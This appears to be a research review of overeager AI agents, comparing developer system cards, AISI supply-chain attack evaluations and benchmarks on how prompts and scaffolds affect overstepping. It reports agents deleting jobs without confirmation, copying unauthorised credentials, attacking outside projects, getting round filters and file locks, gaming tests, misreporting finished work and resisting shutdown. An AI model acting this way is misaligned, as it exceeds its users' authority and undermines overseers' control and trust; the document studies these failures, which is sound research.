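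In one simulated session, Opus 5 broke a clear rule while carrying out a user's request to "clean up the batch". When the session resumed, the agent received a reminder that any deletion needed the user's confirmation in the current turn and that earlier approvals did not carry over. It considered the reminder, decided that the earlier request was enough authorization, and deleted all 120 jobs in the batch. A vague prompt can't explain this, because the reminder covered exactly this situation. A scaffold that blocked deletion until the user confirmed would have prevented it.

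Anthropic also monitored how its own staff used Opus 5. The model tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, about as often as Mythos 5. It did so to finish the user's task, and Anthropic saw no sign that it was pursuing a goal of its own. A completion is a single response, and an agent produces many in one session, so a rate per completion makes the behaviour look rarer than a user would find it. If a session took 200 completions and every attempt fell in a different session, a rate of 0.01% would mean an attempt in 2% of sessions, though the true figure could be much lower.

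Overreach was not a major theme in early users' feedback on Opus 5. Some outside users complained of the opposite, that the model investigated too little or left instructions unfinished. Yet Anthropic reviewed training transcripts and found that the model often added fixes and files nobody had requested. Both can be true, since an agent can neglect part of a request and still do things outside it. Users may also not mind an extra fix, or may not notice it.

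### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI reported a change in the other direction. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes a model that asks for less guidance and keeps going until it finishes the job. This helps users who want to hand over a task, but it also gives the agent fewer chances to find out that the user would object. In separate evaluations of misaligned behaviour in agentic coding, OpenAI found that the next model, GPT-5.6, had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent. OpenAI listed this finding among the six most important things to know about GPT-5.6.

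OpenAI reported an incident in which a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data pipeline running. When a remote job could not read the files it needed, the agent found stored credentials, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job, although the user had not authorized it to find or move credentials.

This closely resembles the GitHub incident with Opus 4.6. Two companies that train their models separately ended up with agents that, when a login was missing, used credentials they had not been given. The resemblance suggests a shared cause but doesn't identify it. Both companies may reward agents for getting past obstacles, or both may use pretraining text in which programmers do the same thing. A missing login may also just be one of the most common obstacles in this kind of work.

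OpenAI and Anthropic use different tests, so we can't use these results to rank their models against each other, but we can compare models from the same company. OpenAI found that overstepping rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, while Anthropic found that reckless actions fell in Opus 5. More capable models therefore do not inevitably overstep more.

### Moonshot's explanation for Kimi K3

When Moonshot AI announced K3, a very large open model, in July 2026, it listed "excessive proactiveness" as one of three limitations (Kimi, 2026). Moonshot attributes this to training that particularly emphasised long, difficult tasks, and says the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it encounters a minor problem or when the user's intent is unclear. It advises anyone who needs firm boundaries to put explicit constraints in the system prompt or in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions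 for coding agents.

Moonshot's explanation is worth taking seriously because the company knows what K3's training contained and has little commercial reason to advertise a flaw in its new model. The explanation also fits the theory, since training on tasks where nobody can answer questions would give a model no reason to ask about minor problems or unclear requests.

But the announcement contains no evidence for the causal claim. Moonshot doesn't report how often K3 makes unexpected decisions, or how it compares with a version trained on fewer long tasks. Its researchers may have run such a comparison, or they may have inferred the cause, as an outsider could, from the behaviour and the training's emphasis on long tasks.

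Moonshot's announcement supports the idea that long-task training matters, but it refers only to "training" and does not attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on transcripts of long tasks could have taught K3 the same habit before any reinforcement learning began.

Long-task training could also lead to more overeager actions just by enabling the model to work for longer. In one demonstration, K3 worked on a chip design for 48 hours without human help. A longer session contains more small problems and unclear points. An agent with a 5% chance of overstepping at each one would overstep at least once in about 10% of sessions that contain two of them, and in about 40% of sessions that contain ten. Moonshot could therefore be right that the training led to more unexpected decisions, even if K3 is no more inclined to overstep than its predecessor.

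How users ran the model may also explain some of what they saw. K3 launched with maximum reasoning effort as the default, and a model that reasons for longer may find more things to do. Moonshot also warns that K3's output can become highly unstable if the scaffold fails to return all of the model's earlier reasoning to it, or if a user switches to K3 mid-session. Users could easily have mistaken this instability for excessive proactiveness.

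Moonshot's advice to write explicit constraints is consistent with its explanation, since training and a vague prompt can both cause the same action. But the announcement doesn't report how well the constraints work. Anthropic's results with Opus 4.6 are a reason for caution, because that model continued to work around impossible graphical tasks even when the system prompt discouraged doing so.

### Whether the behaviour is becoming more common

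The table gives the main comparisons. Each row compares models on the same measure, but figures in different rows are not comparable. The table includes the impossible coding tasks, which measure reward hacking, because Anthropic used them for several successive models.

| Model | Measure | Result | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 55%; Opus 4.1: 80% | Down |
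| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 50%; Opus 4.5: 55% | Slightly down |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Caution about destructive actions in coding scenarios | Better than Opus 4.5 | Overstepping down |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Workarounds in impossible graphical tasks | More than earlier models | Up |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 40%; Sonnet 4.5: 53% | Down |
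| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Workarounds in impossible graphical tasks, default prompt | More than earlier models, including Opus 4.6 | Up |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Destructive actions on production systems | 0.8%; Opus 4.5: 25.0% | Down |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Destructive actions in partly filled-in Claude Code sessions | 18–25%; Opus 4.6: 40–48% | Down |
| Claude Opus 5 | Reckless tool use | Less than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 | Down |
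| Claude Opus 5 | Ignoring explicit constraints | About level with Opus 4.8, slightly more than Mythos 5 | Little change |
| Claude Opus 5 | Getting round filters or network restrictions | Under 0.01% of completions, similar to Mythos 5 | Little change |
| GPT-5.6 | Going beyond the user's intent in agentic coding | More than GPT-5.5 | Up |
| Kimi K3 | Unexpected decisions on the user's behalf | Warning without a rate | Unknown |

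Among Anthropic's models, destructive actions in coding became less common in every comparison here, but workarounds in graphical computer use became more common in both models released in February 2026. Anthropic later reported no significant regressions for Opus 5 on a group of audit measures that included misaligned behaviour in graphical interfaces. That audit covered far more than impossible tasks, so it doesn't show whether the rise in workarounds has reversed.

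The evidence for a general decline is also weaker than the number of rows showing a decrease suggests, because three of those rows concern reward hacking and most come from a single company. Destructive actions may have fallen faster than other kinds of overstepping because developers can more easily spot them and discourage them in training. An agent that reads a file it shouldn't or adds an unwanted feature leaves less obvious damage.

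### What else changed between models

Developers change their tests as well as their models. Opus 4.5 graded the coding scenarios for the two 4.6 models, while Mythos 5 judged the broad audit of Opus 5. A stricter judge can make unchanged behaviour look worse. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores in its audit depend on the mix of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models. Comparisons within one system card are therefore more reliable than trends across several.

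Monitoring of real use has a similar problem. Suppose two successive models get round a restriction equally often, but the monitor catches 50% of cases with the first and 80% with the second. The reported rate will rise by 60% with no change in behaviour. The number of incidents also depends on how many people use a model and what they give it to do. Employees used test versions of Opus 4.6 more widely as development went on, so incidents would probably have accumulated even at a constant rate. Users who come to trust an agent may also give it longer jobs and wider permissions, which would give it more opportunities to overstep.

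Anthropic compared how often Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 misrepresented how much work they had completed, and two methods produced opposite results. For the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined conversations from its website and app that outside users had rated or automatic filters had flagged. In these live conversations, Opus 4.6 misrepresented its work more often than Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic then took older conversations that contained such problems and had both models write new replies. In those replies, Opus 4.6 misrepresented its work less often.

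The second method has a flaw that would be particularly serious for overeager actions. If a model asked the user a question before reaching the point of interest, Anthropic often had to leave that reply out of the results, even though a cautious agent should ask. For example, if an old model oversteps in 20 of 100 runs and asks in another 20, leaving out the runs in which it asks gives a rate of 20 in 80, or 25%. If a new model oversteps in 12 of 100 runs and asks in 52, its rate is 12 in 48, also 25%. The new model oversteps 40% less often, but its calculated rate is the same.

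Anthropic identified seven common types of problem in conversations on a website and app, including invented facts and hostility towards the user. None of the seven was exceeding the user's authority. These conversations are also weak evidence about coding agents, because a chat usually gives a model fewer files and systems to act on than a coding session does.

A new model usually differs from the old one in several ways, so even a perfect count of overeager actions would not show what caused them. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, for example, the knowledge cutoff moved from May 2025 to May 2026, and Anthropic had a chance to respond to the problems it had found in February. If its training penalized reckless actions, reinforcement learning could have caused both an earlier rise in overeager behaviour and the later fall. Neither the fall in Opus 5 nor the rise in GPT-5.6 therefore shows whether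 reinforcement learning makes models overeager.

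## Whether overeager actions rose with the amount of reinforcement learning

If agentic reinforcement learning makes models overeager, then models that received more of it should overstep more, other things being equal. To check this within a family of models, we need to know how much of this training each model received and how often each oversteps on the same test. Developers have published a few figures on the amount of training and, since 2026, a fair number on how often models overstep, but almost never both for the same models.

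### What developers have disclosed

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company said it had increased training compute for reinforcement learning by another order of magnitude. Observers took this to mean roughly ten times the amount used for o3's predecessor, o1, but OpenAI gave no absolute figure. It also said it had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 to use tools, so part of the increase went to agentic training, but nobody outside the company knows how much.

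xAI made a similar claim in July 2025. It said that Grok 4 had received about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as the reasoning version of Grok 3, which brought this stage to about the scale of pretraining.

In September 2025, DeepSeek put the training of its reasoning model R1 at about 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000. That is 5% to 6% of the hours it had reported for pretraining the underlying model. In its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company said that its post-training budget exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining, and that it had built more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for agentic tasks. Post-training covers everything after pretraining, including fine-tuning, so its share is an upper limit on the share spent on reinforcement learning.

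Moonshot AI describes its training methods but doesn't give total amounts of reinforcement learning. It explains how it generated tool-use tasks on a large scale in its Kimi K2 report (July 2025), and how it trained a model to direct many agents in parallel in its K2.5 report (early 2026). In its K3 announcement (July 2026), it doesn't disclose how much it trained the model on long tasks.

Independent estimates fill some of the gap but can be far off. In early 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning had cost about $1 million, over three times what DeepSeek later reported, even though R1 was an open model with a detailed paper. Epoch's Josh You argued in *How Far Can Reasoning Models Scale?* (May 2025) that reinforcement learning compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months for much more than a year, because by then it would use most of the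 compute available for training. If he was right, the increases between models released in 2026 were probably much smaller than the one from o1 to o3.

Outsiders have almost no information about how much reinforcement learning went into the closed models of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and training in two paragraphs, which mention reinforcement learning but don't give the compute, number of steps or number of environments. Anthropic's system cards don't give an amount either.

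| Models compared | Disclosed amount of reinforcement learning | Overeager rate on a common test |
|---|---|---|
| o1 and o3 | About ten times more for o3 (April 2025) | None public |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | About ten times more for Grok 4 (July 2025) | None public |
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.2 | 5–6% of pretraining for R1; all post-training above 10% for V3.2 (September and December 2025) | None public |
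| Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3 | Methods only | None public |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Not disclosed | Several |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 | Not disclosed | Several |

No family has an entry in both columns. DeepSeek is the closest to usable, because its models are open and anyone could run them all through one test of overeager actions. Even then, the amounts of reinforcement learning wouldn't separate agentic training from training on mathematics and other single-answer problems, where a model has no opportunity to delete files.

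### Splitting the rate in two

The remaining argument is looser and rests on timing. Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning in 2025, and reports of overeager agents multiplied in 2025 and 2026. Its main weakness is that the same agents also became more capable, which gives them more chances to overstep.

The overall rate of overeager actions is a product:

overall rate = reaching rate × crossing rate

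Suppose that an earlier model arrives at a boundary in 20% of its runs and crosses it in 10% of those, so that it oversteps in 2% of all runs. A later model arrives in 60% and crosses in 25% of those, which makes 15%. The rise of 13 percentage points splits up as follows:

- Reaching alone: (60% − 20%) × 10% = 4 points.
- Crossing alone: 20% × (25% − 10%) = 3 points.
- The two together: (60% − 20%) × (25% − 10%) = 6 points.

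If the crossing rate had stayed at 10%, the overall rate would still have tripled, from 2% to 6%, even though the model would have been no more likely to cross a boundary when it met one. A company that counted incidents might well conclude from the increase that its latest round of training had made the model reckless.

The 6 joint points can't be attributed to either factor alone. Returning the later model's crossing rate to 10% lowers the overall rate by 9 points, while returning its reaching rate to 20% instead lowers it by 10. As with smoking and drinking in Rothman and Greenland's example, the two effects add up to more than the total increase, because both include the joint points.

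The measured crossing rate can also rise without a change in disposition, because the two models may reach different kinds of boundary. Suppose both models cross ordinary boundaries 5% of the time and especially tempting ones, deep inside long tasks, 45% of the time. If one in eight of the boundaries the earlier model reaches is tempting, its crossing rate is 10%. If half of those the later model reaches are tempting, its rate is 25%. These are the same rates as in the example above, but here the two models would behave identically at any given boundary. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting every run at the same boundary.

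### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, found the most striking recent rise in overeager actions. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed OpenAI's models in simulated hacking exercises with instructions that listed the networks the agent was allowed to attack. The agent started with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The researchers tested whether the agent would attack an open-source project on the internet to reach its assigned target. Other AI models simulated all the results, so nothing real was harmed.

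GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The GPT-5.5 figure comes from fewer scenarios. The attacks fit the definition of an overeager action, but they are more extreme than most in coding. The setting was also a hacking contest, which may lead a model to treat the rules as looser.

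These percentages count only attacks that delivered malicious code. Before that, an agent had to notice the outside project, decide to attack it, write the code, and set up a false identity to submit it. In some runs, the agent was stuck at the identity step until its budget ran out. An agent that decided to attack but lacked the skill to finish therefore counted as not attacking. Each percentage in effect combines how often agents reached the opportunity, chose to take it, and managed to finish.

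We can still put a lower limit on how often each model went ahead when it had the chance. For Astra the minimum is 29.2%, which assumes that it had the chance in every run. For Sol the minimum is only 6.3%, but its true rate could be as high as Astra's if it reached the opportunity and finished the attack about a fifth as often as Astra did.

Sol is certainly the weaker hacker, but whether a gap that large is plausible depends on the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates of 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol on long cyberattack scenarios. If Sol had got 27/59 as many chances to attack as Astra and had taken them as readily, it would have completed attacks in about 13% of runs. Its actual rate was half that, which would leave room for a change in disposition. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a far wider gap on another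 test, in which Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run and Sol in none. By that measure, ability could explain the whole difference. Neither test measures how often a model reaches the opportunity in AISI's scenarios, so this arithmetic shows only that the answer depends heavily on a number we don't have.

A follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence because it ran the evaluation on eight models and examined their reasoning. All eight often investigated an outside target, so the differences arose mostly after that point. When Sol held back, it mainly reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful, whereas GPT-5.5 mainly expected practical barriers. A model's written reasons may not be its real ones, and the researchers call this part of the analysis indicative.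 But it suggests that GPT-5.5's zero rate was due in good part to a lack of means, and Sol's low rate more to restraint. If so, greater ability explains the difference between GPT-5.5 and Sol well, but explains the difference between Sol and Astra less completely.

Among several other differences, Astra was much more likely than Sol to suspect that its surroundings were fake. In 89% of its follow-up runs, Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, against 24% for Sol. Souly and colleagues think this suspicion may have caused some of its attacks, and a model that attacks only what it believes to be a simulation is less dangerous than its attack rate implies. However, Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of the flaws it claimed to have found in the simulation did not exist.

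AISI switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so differences in filtering can't explain the gap between the two versions. The results don't show how often a deployed Astra would complete such an attack with its filters on. But the safety training inside the model stayed in place, and it changed between the two versions along with everything else.

Astra's attack rate also depended on the design of the test. In an earlier version with a less realistic simulation, what was nominally the same model attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%), less than half the later rate of 29.2%. The later rate is therefore not a fixed property of Astra, but the comparison with Sol still holds because both models took the same test.

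In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early testing, it asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs, whereas Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. This is some evidence against the idea that training simply teaches agents not to ask. The scaffold always replied with the same automatic message, telling the agent to carry on and use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this as permission. Evaluation scaffolds commonly use such messages. If training scaffolds do too, a model could learn that asking is always followed by a go-ahead, but OpenAI hasn't described what replies its agents get during training.

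### Tests in which Astra oversteps less

The two models rank in the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests. Two of these tests start each run just after the agent has met a restriction, which fixes the reaching rate at close to 100%. In one, a second model has refused to let the agent run a command. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the agent has met a barrier in its working environment, such as a message denying access. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so it can't have trained Astra on them directly.

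Astra must have been more willing to overstep in AISI's scenarios than in OpenAI's, because reaching more boundaries can't by itself explain its result. If Astra had crossed 19% of the time in AISI's scenarios, it would have had to reach the opportunity in 154% of runs, which is impossible. Sol's result doesn't raise this problem, since a 64% crossing rate would produce its 6.3% if it reached the opportunity in about 10% of runs. Astra's result means that a model has no single crossing rate that applies in every situation.

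The type of task doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI also ran a hacking test. OpenAI took very hard exercises and planted a second copy of the answer in a system that the agent had no authority to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a serious attack on that system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In both this test and AISI's, the agent can hardly solve the hacking exercise honestly but could take a forbidden shortcut, yet the models rank in opposite orders. OpenAI designed its test after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. It says it did not build matching training tasks, but its training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions when they come up in other tasks. Such penalties may have taught Astra to leave the systems that run an evaluation alone without teaching it to do the same with a stranger's software project.

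For ordinary coding, OpenAI's replay of its employees' work is more relevant than either. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from Codex, its coding agent, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, and had both models write that turn, so they had the same task, history and permissions. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, but Astra got more flags for searching for credentials. The method covers only one turn, so it would miss misbehaviour that develops over a long session, but it shows that overstepping did not increase in every category with Astra, the newer and more capable model.

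### The case for training, and the reply

Each of three successive OpenAI models completed more attacks than the one before, and the second apparently stopped short more because of restraint than lack of ability. The way the models decide whether to carry out an attack therefore seems to have changed. Post-training shapes decisions of this kind, which is a reason to read the trend as an effect of training even without a precise figure for compute.

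Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed attacks in 60% of runs, more than any other model that Järviniemi and colleagues tested. They also recreated a real incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer of an open-source project, and added more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When allowed to carry on with the task, it attacked every time, even with 16 pieces of evidence added. This gap between its answers and its actions during a long task is roughly what one would expect if safety training worked in conversation while agentic training rewarded completion.

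The invalid arguments that Mythos 5 gave about the maintainer also all supported the conclusion that he was simulated and the attack could go on. Weaker Anthropic models gave fewer such arguments, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect training that favours task completion, but say their evidence is indirect because they lack information about how the models were trained. Outsiders can't settle the matter by comparing release dates when a government institute that worked closely with Anthropic on the investigation couldn't settle it.

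A counterargument is that longer tasks and wider permissions would have produced much of the trend anyway, by raising the reaching rate. This explains a growing number of incidents in real use very well, but it explains AISI's comparison less well, because every model in it had the same tools, instructions and turn limit.

The trend is also less steady than the results for the three OpenAI models suggest. In July 2026 AISI reported how often models cheated in its ordinary hacking tests. According to The Decoder, the rates were roughly flat, at 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for Sol. Among Anthropic's models, the rate of completed attacks rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell to 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic probably did not cut its reinforcement learning by anything like that proportion. It is more likely that the training rewarded different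 behavior, or that the later models detected the test. The possibility of being in an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but far more often in the newer models' runs. When Anthropic recreated the incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, though still at rates Anthropic found concerning.

Even if the reply is correct, reinforcement learning may still have caused additional oversteps. If it helps agents take on longer tasks, it may have done so without changing the model's disposition, as with Kimi K3. Users' decisions to grant wider permissions are a separate cause. A developer can lower the crossing rate by penalizing oversteps in training, but lowering the reaching rate requires narrower permissions or shorter tasks.

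A full set of compute figures would not settle the question by itself either, because more reinforcement learning can raise or lower the crossing rate, depending on what it rewards. OpenAI says it changed both its pretraining data and its grading during reinforcement learning to make Astra better aligned. Even if it published the amount of training for Sol and Astra, a comparison between them would still reflect differences in the kind of training as well as the amount.

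## Tests that change the prompt or the scaffold and keep the model

Successive models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate one cause. Several research groups have instead kept the model fixed and changed the request or the software around the model. If the rate of overeager actions then changes, training can't explain the change, because the same trained model produced both results. Such tests can show that a prompt or a scaffold matters, but it is harder to say whether they are evidence against training as a cause.

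### Stating the limits of a task

While building their benchmark, Qu and colleagues noticed that if the prompt states what the agent may touch, the agent only has to match its actions to the text, and the test no longer measures whether it can work out the limits for itself. They therefore wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a paragraph on the scope of the user's consent, and ran both in Claude Code with three models. Removing the paragraph raised the overeager rate from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6.

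Nothing else in the prompts differed, so the missing paragraph is the likely cause of the increase, but the size of the effect is less certain. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 pilot scenarios by hand and treat the pilot result as an upper bound. The result was also unstable, since MiniMax-M2.7 without the paragraph overstepped in 21.1% of one generated version of the set and 6.6% of another. In the main set of 500 scenarios, they varied five features at once, including the style of the request, the number of distracting files and how clearly the prompt stated the limits. GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of the scenarios that left the limits unstated and 11.8% of those that stated them explicitly, compared with 13.2% and 10.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Neither model's difference is statistically significant.

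Stating the scope in the prompt therefore helps a great deal in some situations but only slightly across a broader mix. In the main set, these two models still overstepped in more than a tenth of the scenarios with prompts that specified what was out of bounds.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, examined which missing detail in a request does the most damage. They took 69 kinds of operations work, such as deleting stale branches from a code repository or rolling back a release, and wrote 32 versions of each request. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. The environment and the correct action stayed the same. Five scaffold-model pairs ran the resulting 2,208 prompts with nobody to confirm their actions.

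The agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, or 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. How precisely the request described the target mattered most. When it named one exact target, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted ended with the right action and nothing more. With the vaguest description, only 8.6% did, and in 75.1% the agent acted on something the user had not meant. A vague description of the action had a smaller effect, lowering the share of correct runs from 50.9% to 29.4%. The agents were hardly more careful when the stakes were higher, acting in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% of runs where it would have spread.

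Some of these oversteps are closer to wrong guesses than to overreach. If a user asks an agent to delete "the old branch" and it picks the wrong one, it was trying to make the one deletion the user authorized. But it could have asked which branch the user meant, and how often the agents asked depended mainly on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs in the OpenCode scaffold and in 44.5% in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4, which Ji and colleagues tested only in OpenCode, asked in 1.7%. All the agents received the same vague requests, so vagueness can't explain the gap.

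### A locked file and six wordings

A file permission is a firmer boundary than a hint in a request, although it comes with no explanation. In *Door's Locked, Try the Window*, Agrawal, Gil and Scheurer (2026) planted bugs in FastAPI, a widely used web framework, and asked agents to make a failing test pass. They locked the source file containing the bug in five of the eight tasks, and in the other three they locked the test file, which checked for the wrong behaviour. Neither kind of task was possible to complete honestly, so any agent that ended with a passing test had got round the lock or changed the test. The agents discovered the lock only when an edit failed.

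Agents given a plain request got past a locked source file in 89% to 100% of runs. For a locked test file, the rates were 40% for Opus 4.6, 66% for Sonnet 4.6 and 94% for GPT-5.4. The test-file rates may be lower because an agent can still fix the bug when the test is locked, so it has something to show the user before it stops.

Agrawal and colleagues then varied the wording of the request without changing the scaffold's instructions. The table shows the share of runs in which each agent got past a locked source file.

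| What the user wrote | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain bug report | 100% | 89% | 99% |
| A pasted error log and "can you fix this?" | 98% | 94% | 10% |
| The plain report, plus a warning not to edit read-only files | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| The plain report, plus a ban on gaining access and creating workarounds | 24% | 22% | 94% |
| Either of two requests to stop and report the problem | 0% | 0% | 0% |

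Each figure below the first row rests on only ten runs per task for each wording, so small differences mean little. The large differences show that the effect of wording is hard to predict. Pasting in an error log, which prohibits nothing, nearly stopped the behavior in GPT-5.4 but barely changed it in the two Claude models. The short warning had no effect on the Claude models, perhaps because agents often took it to forbid only direct edits to the file, and the transcripts show them reaching the same result by another route. The longer ban worked fairly well on the Claude models but failed on GPT-5.4. Agrawal and colleagues concede that its ambiguous grammar could be read as an invitation to create a workaround.

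Only the instruction to stop and report worked every time, in 480 runs across all eight tasks. A prohibition rules out one way of succeeding but leaves success as the goal, whereas an instruction to report gives the agent another way to do what the user asked, which would explain why it works better. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on passing tests causes the pattern, which agrees with the theory, but they didn't compare training methods. They also ran each model only in its own company's scaffold, so they can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

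Studies of reward hacking have found similar effects of wording. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* reports that four models given an impossible sorting task often gamed the tests, sometimes when the prompt explicitly prohibited it. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues) found that agents exploited a visible score sooner when the user pressured them, and exploited it less when the wording discouraged exploitation.

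### Changing the scaffold

Qu and colleagues also ran the same models in different scaffolds. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of scenarios in OpenHands, 5.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, 10.4% in Google's Gemini CLI and 27.7% in Claude Code. The low rate in OpenHands wasn't due to less work getting done, since the three models that ran in every scaffold completed 74.8% of tasks there, compared with 69.9% in Claude Code.

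It isn't clear which part of the scaffold makes the difference. Qu and colleagues credit the way OpenHands has agents ask before they continue, but they switched off its confirmation step for the test. They also left each scaffold's own system prompt and tools in place, so part of the scaffold effect may come from the standing instructions in those prompts. The disputed category of scenario, in which human checkers rejected some of the automatic flags, explains little. In a repeat run with Claude Code and GLM-4.6, it accounted for 11 of 62 flags, and leaving it out would lower the rate only from 12.4% to about 10.5%.

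For *SNARE*, Qu and colleagues spread 10,000 runs over four scaffolds and five models and scored 19.51% of the runs as overeager. They warn that this isn't an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary work. A sampling program steered some of the runs towards the kinds of scenario in which the agent being tested had already overstepped. Each scenario also added one or two pressures, such as a deadline, a bait file or the line "Feel free to clean up anything else", which a reasonable agent could take as permission. The scoring rules counted any net addition or removal of files as overstepping, even where the user would have accepted it.

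Rates ranged from 4.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI to 57.2% for GLM-5 in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute 56.1% of the variation between pairings to the scaffold, 20.8% to the model, and the rest to the interaction between them. These shares might suggest that scaffolds matter more than twice as much as the models, including their training.

These shares depend heavily on which scaffolds and models the researchers chose. An ordinary analysis of variance on the published rates, which is simpler than the method Qu and colleagues used, gives similar shares of about 57% for the scaffold, 17% for the model and 26% for the interaction. Without OpenHands, the same calculation gives 9% for the scaffold, 50% for the model and 41% for the interaction.

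OpenHands is also a weak basis for a general claim, because its position reversed between the two benchmarks. With Sonnet 4.6, it had the lowest rate of any scaffold in the first, at 1.1%, and the highest in the second, at 42.8%. Qu and colleagues think the steering of runs and the new rule about added and removed files both raised the rates in *SNARE*. If agents in OpenHands often leave working files behind, the new rule would flag them even when they touched nothing that mattered to the user. The two benchmarks also handled some background settings differently.

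In tests by Ji and colleagues, by contrast, the scaffold made almost no difference to how often agents overstepped, but the model did. Haiku 4.5 overstepped in 27.9% of runs in OpenCode and 27.0% in Claude Code. Codex-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, did so in 32.2% in OpenCode and 32.6% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. When they kept OpenCode and changed the model, the rate varied from 27.9% to 46.3%.

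The scaffold did affect how often Codex-5.1-mini asked questions. It asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex gives it a dedicated way to ask the user. But the extra questions in Codex mostly replaced correct actions. Only 15.5% of runs in Codex ended with the right action and nothing more, compared with 25.3% in OpenCode, while the rate of oversteps was about the same. More questions therefore don't guarantee fewer oversteps, because an agent may ask in cases where it would have acted correctly.

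Scaffolds still matter, and OpenAI has reported that its production prompt and scaffold together cut misbehaviour more than a hundredfold. But the evidence doesn't support a general figure for how much of the behaviour comes from the scaffold.

### Eagerness as a setting

Developers also treat this behaviour as something customers can adjust. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5, from August 2025, explains how to control what it calls "agentic eagerness". To reduce it, the guide suggests lower reasoning effort, a limit on tool calls and clear stopping conditions. To increase it, the guide suggests telling the model to keep going until it has solved the problem and to settle uncertain points without returning to the user. OpenAI also recommends varying the threshold for asking the user by tool, so that an agent is more likely to ask before deleting a file than before searching for one.

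A programmer who puts the second kind of instruction into a scaffold can make an agent less likely to ask, without changing the model. A prompt could plausibly cause overeager actions this way, particularly as the user may never see the instruction. However, the guide is practical advice and contains no measurements of how often agents overstep under each wording.

In one of its examples, excessive searching resulted from the combination of a prompt and a model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had instructed models to be thorough when gathering information about a project. The instruction had worked well with older models, but it led GPT-5 to search too much on small tasks because GPT-5 already gathered information readily. The wording had not changed, so something in the new model made it excessive.

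### The dispute over shutdown

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether a similar result came from the models or from the instructions. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had models solve a series of simple math problems. Partway through, the models were warned that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs even when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown, and far more often without that instruction.

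Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions could explain the resistance to shutdown. The prompt included instructions to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, but did not specify which took priority. When they added that allowing the shutdown took precedence over the remaining problems, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. They concluded that the models had been trying to complete the task as they understood it, and that a drive for self-preservation was not needed to explain the resistance.

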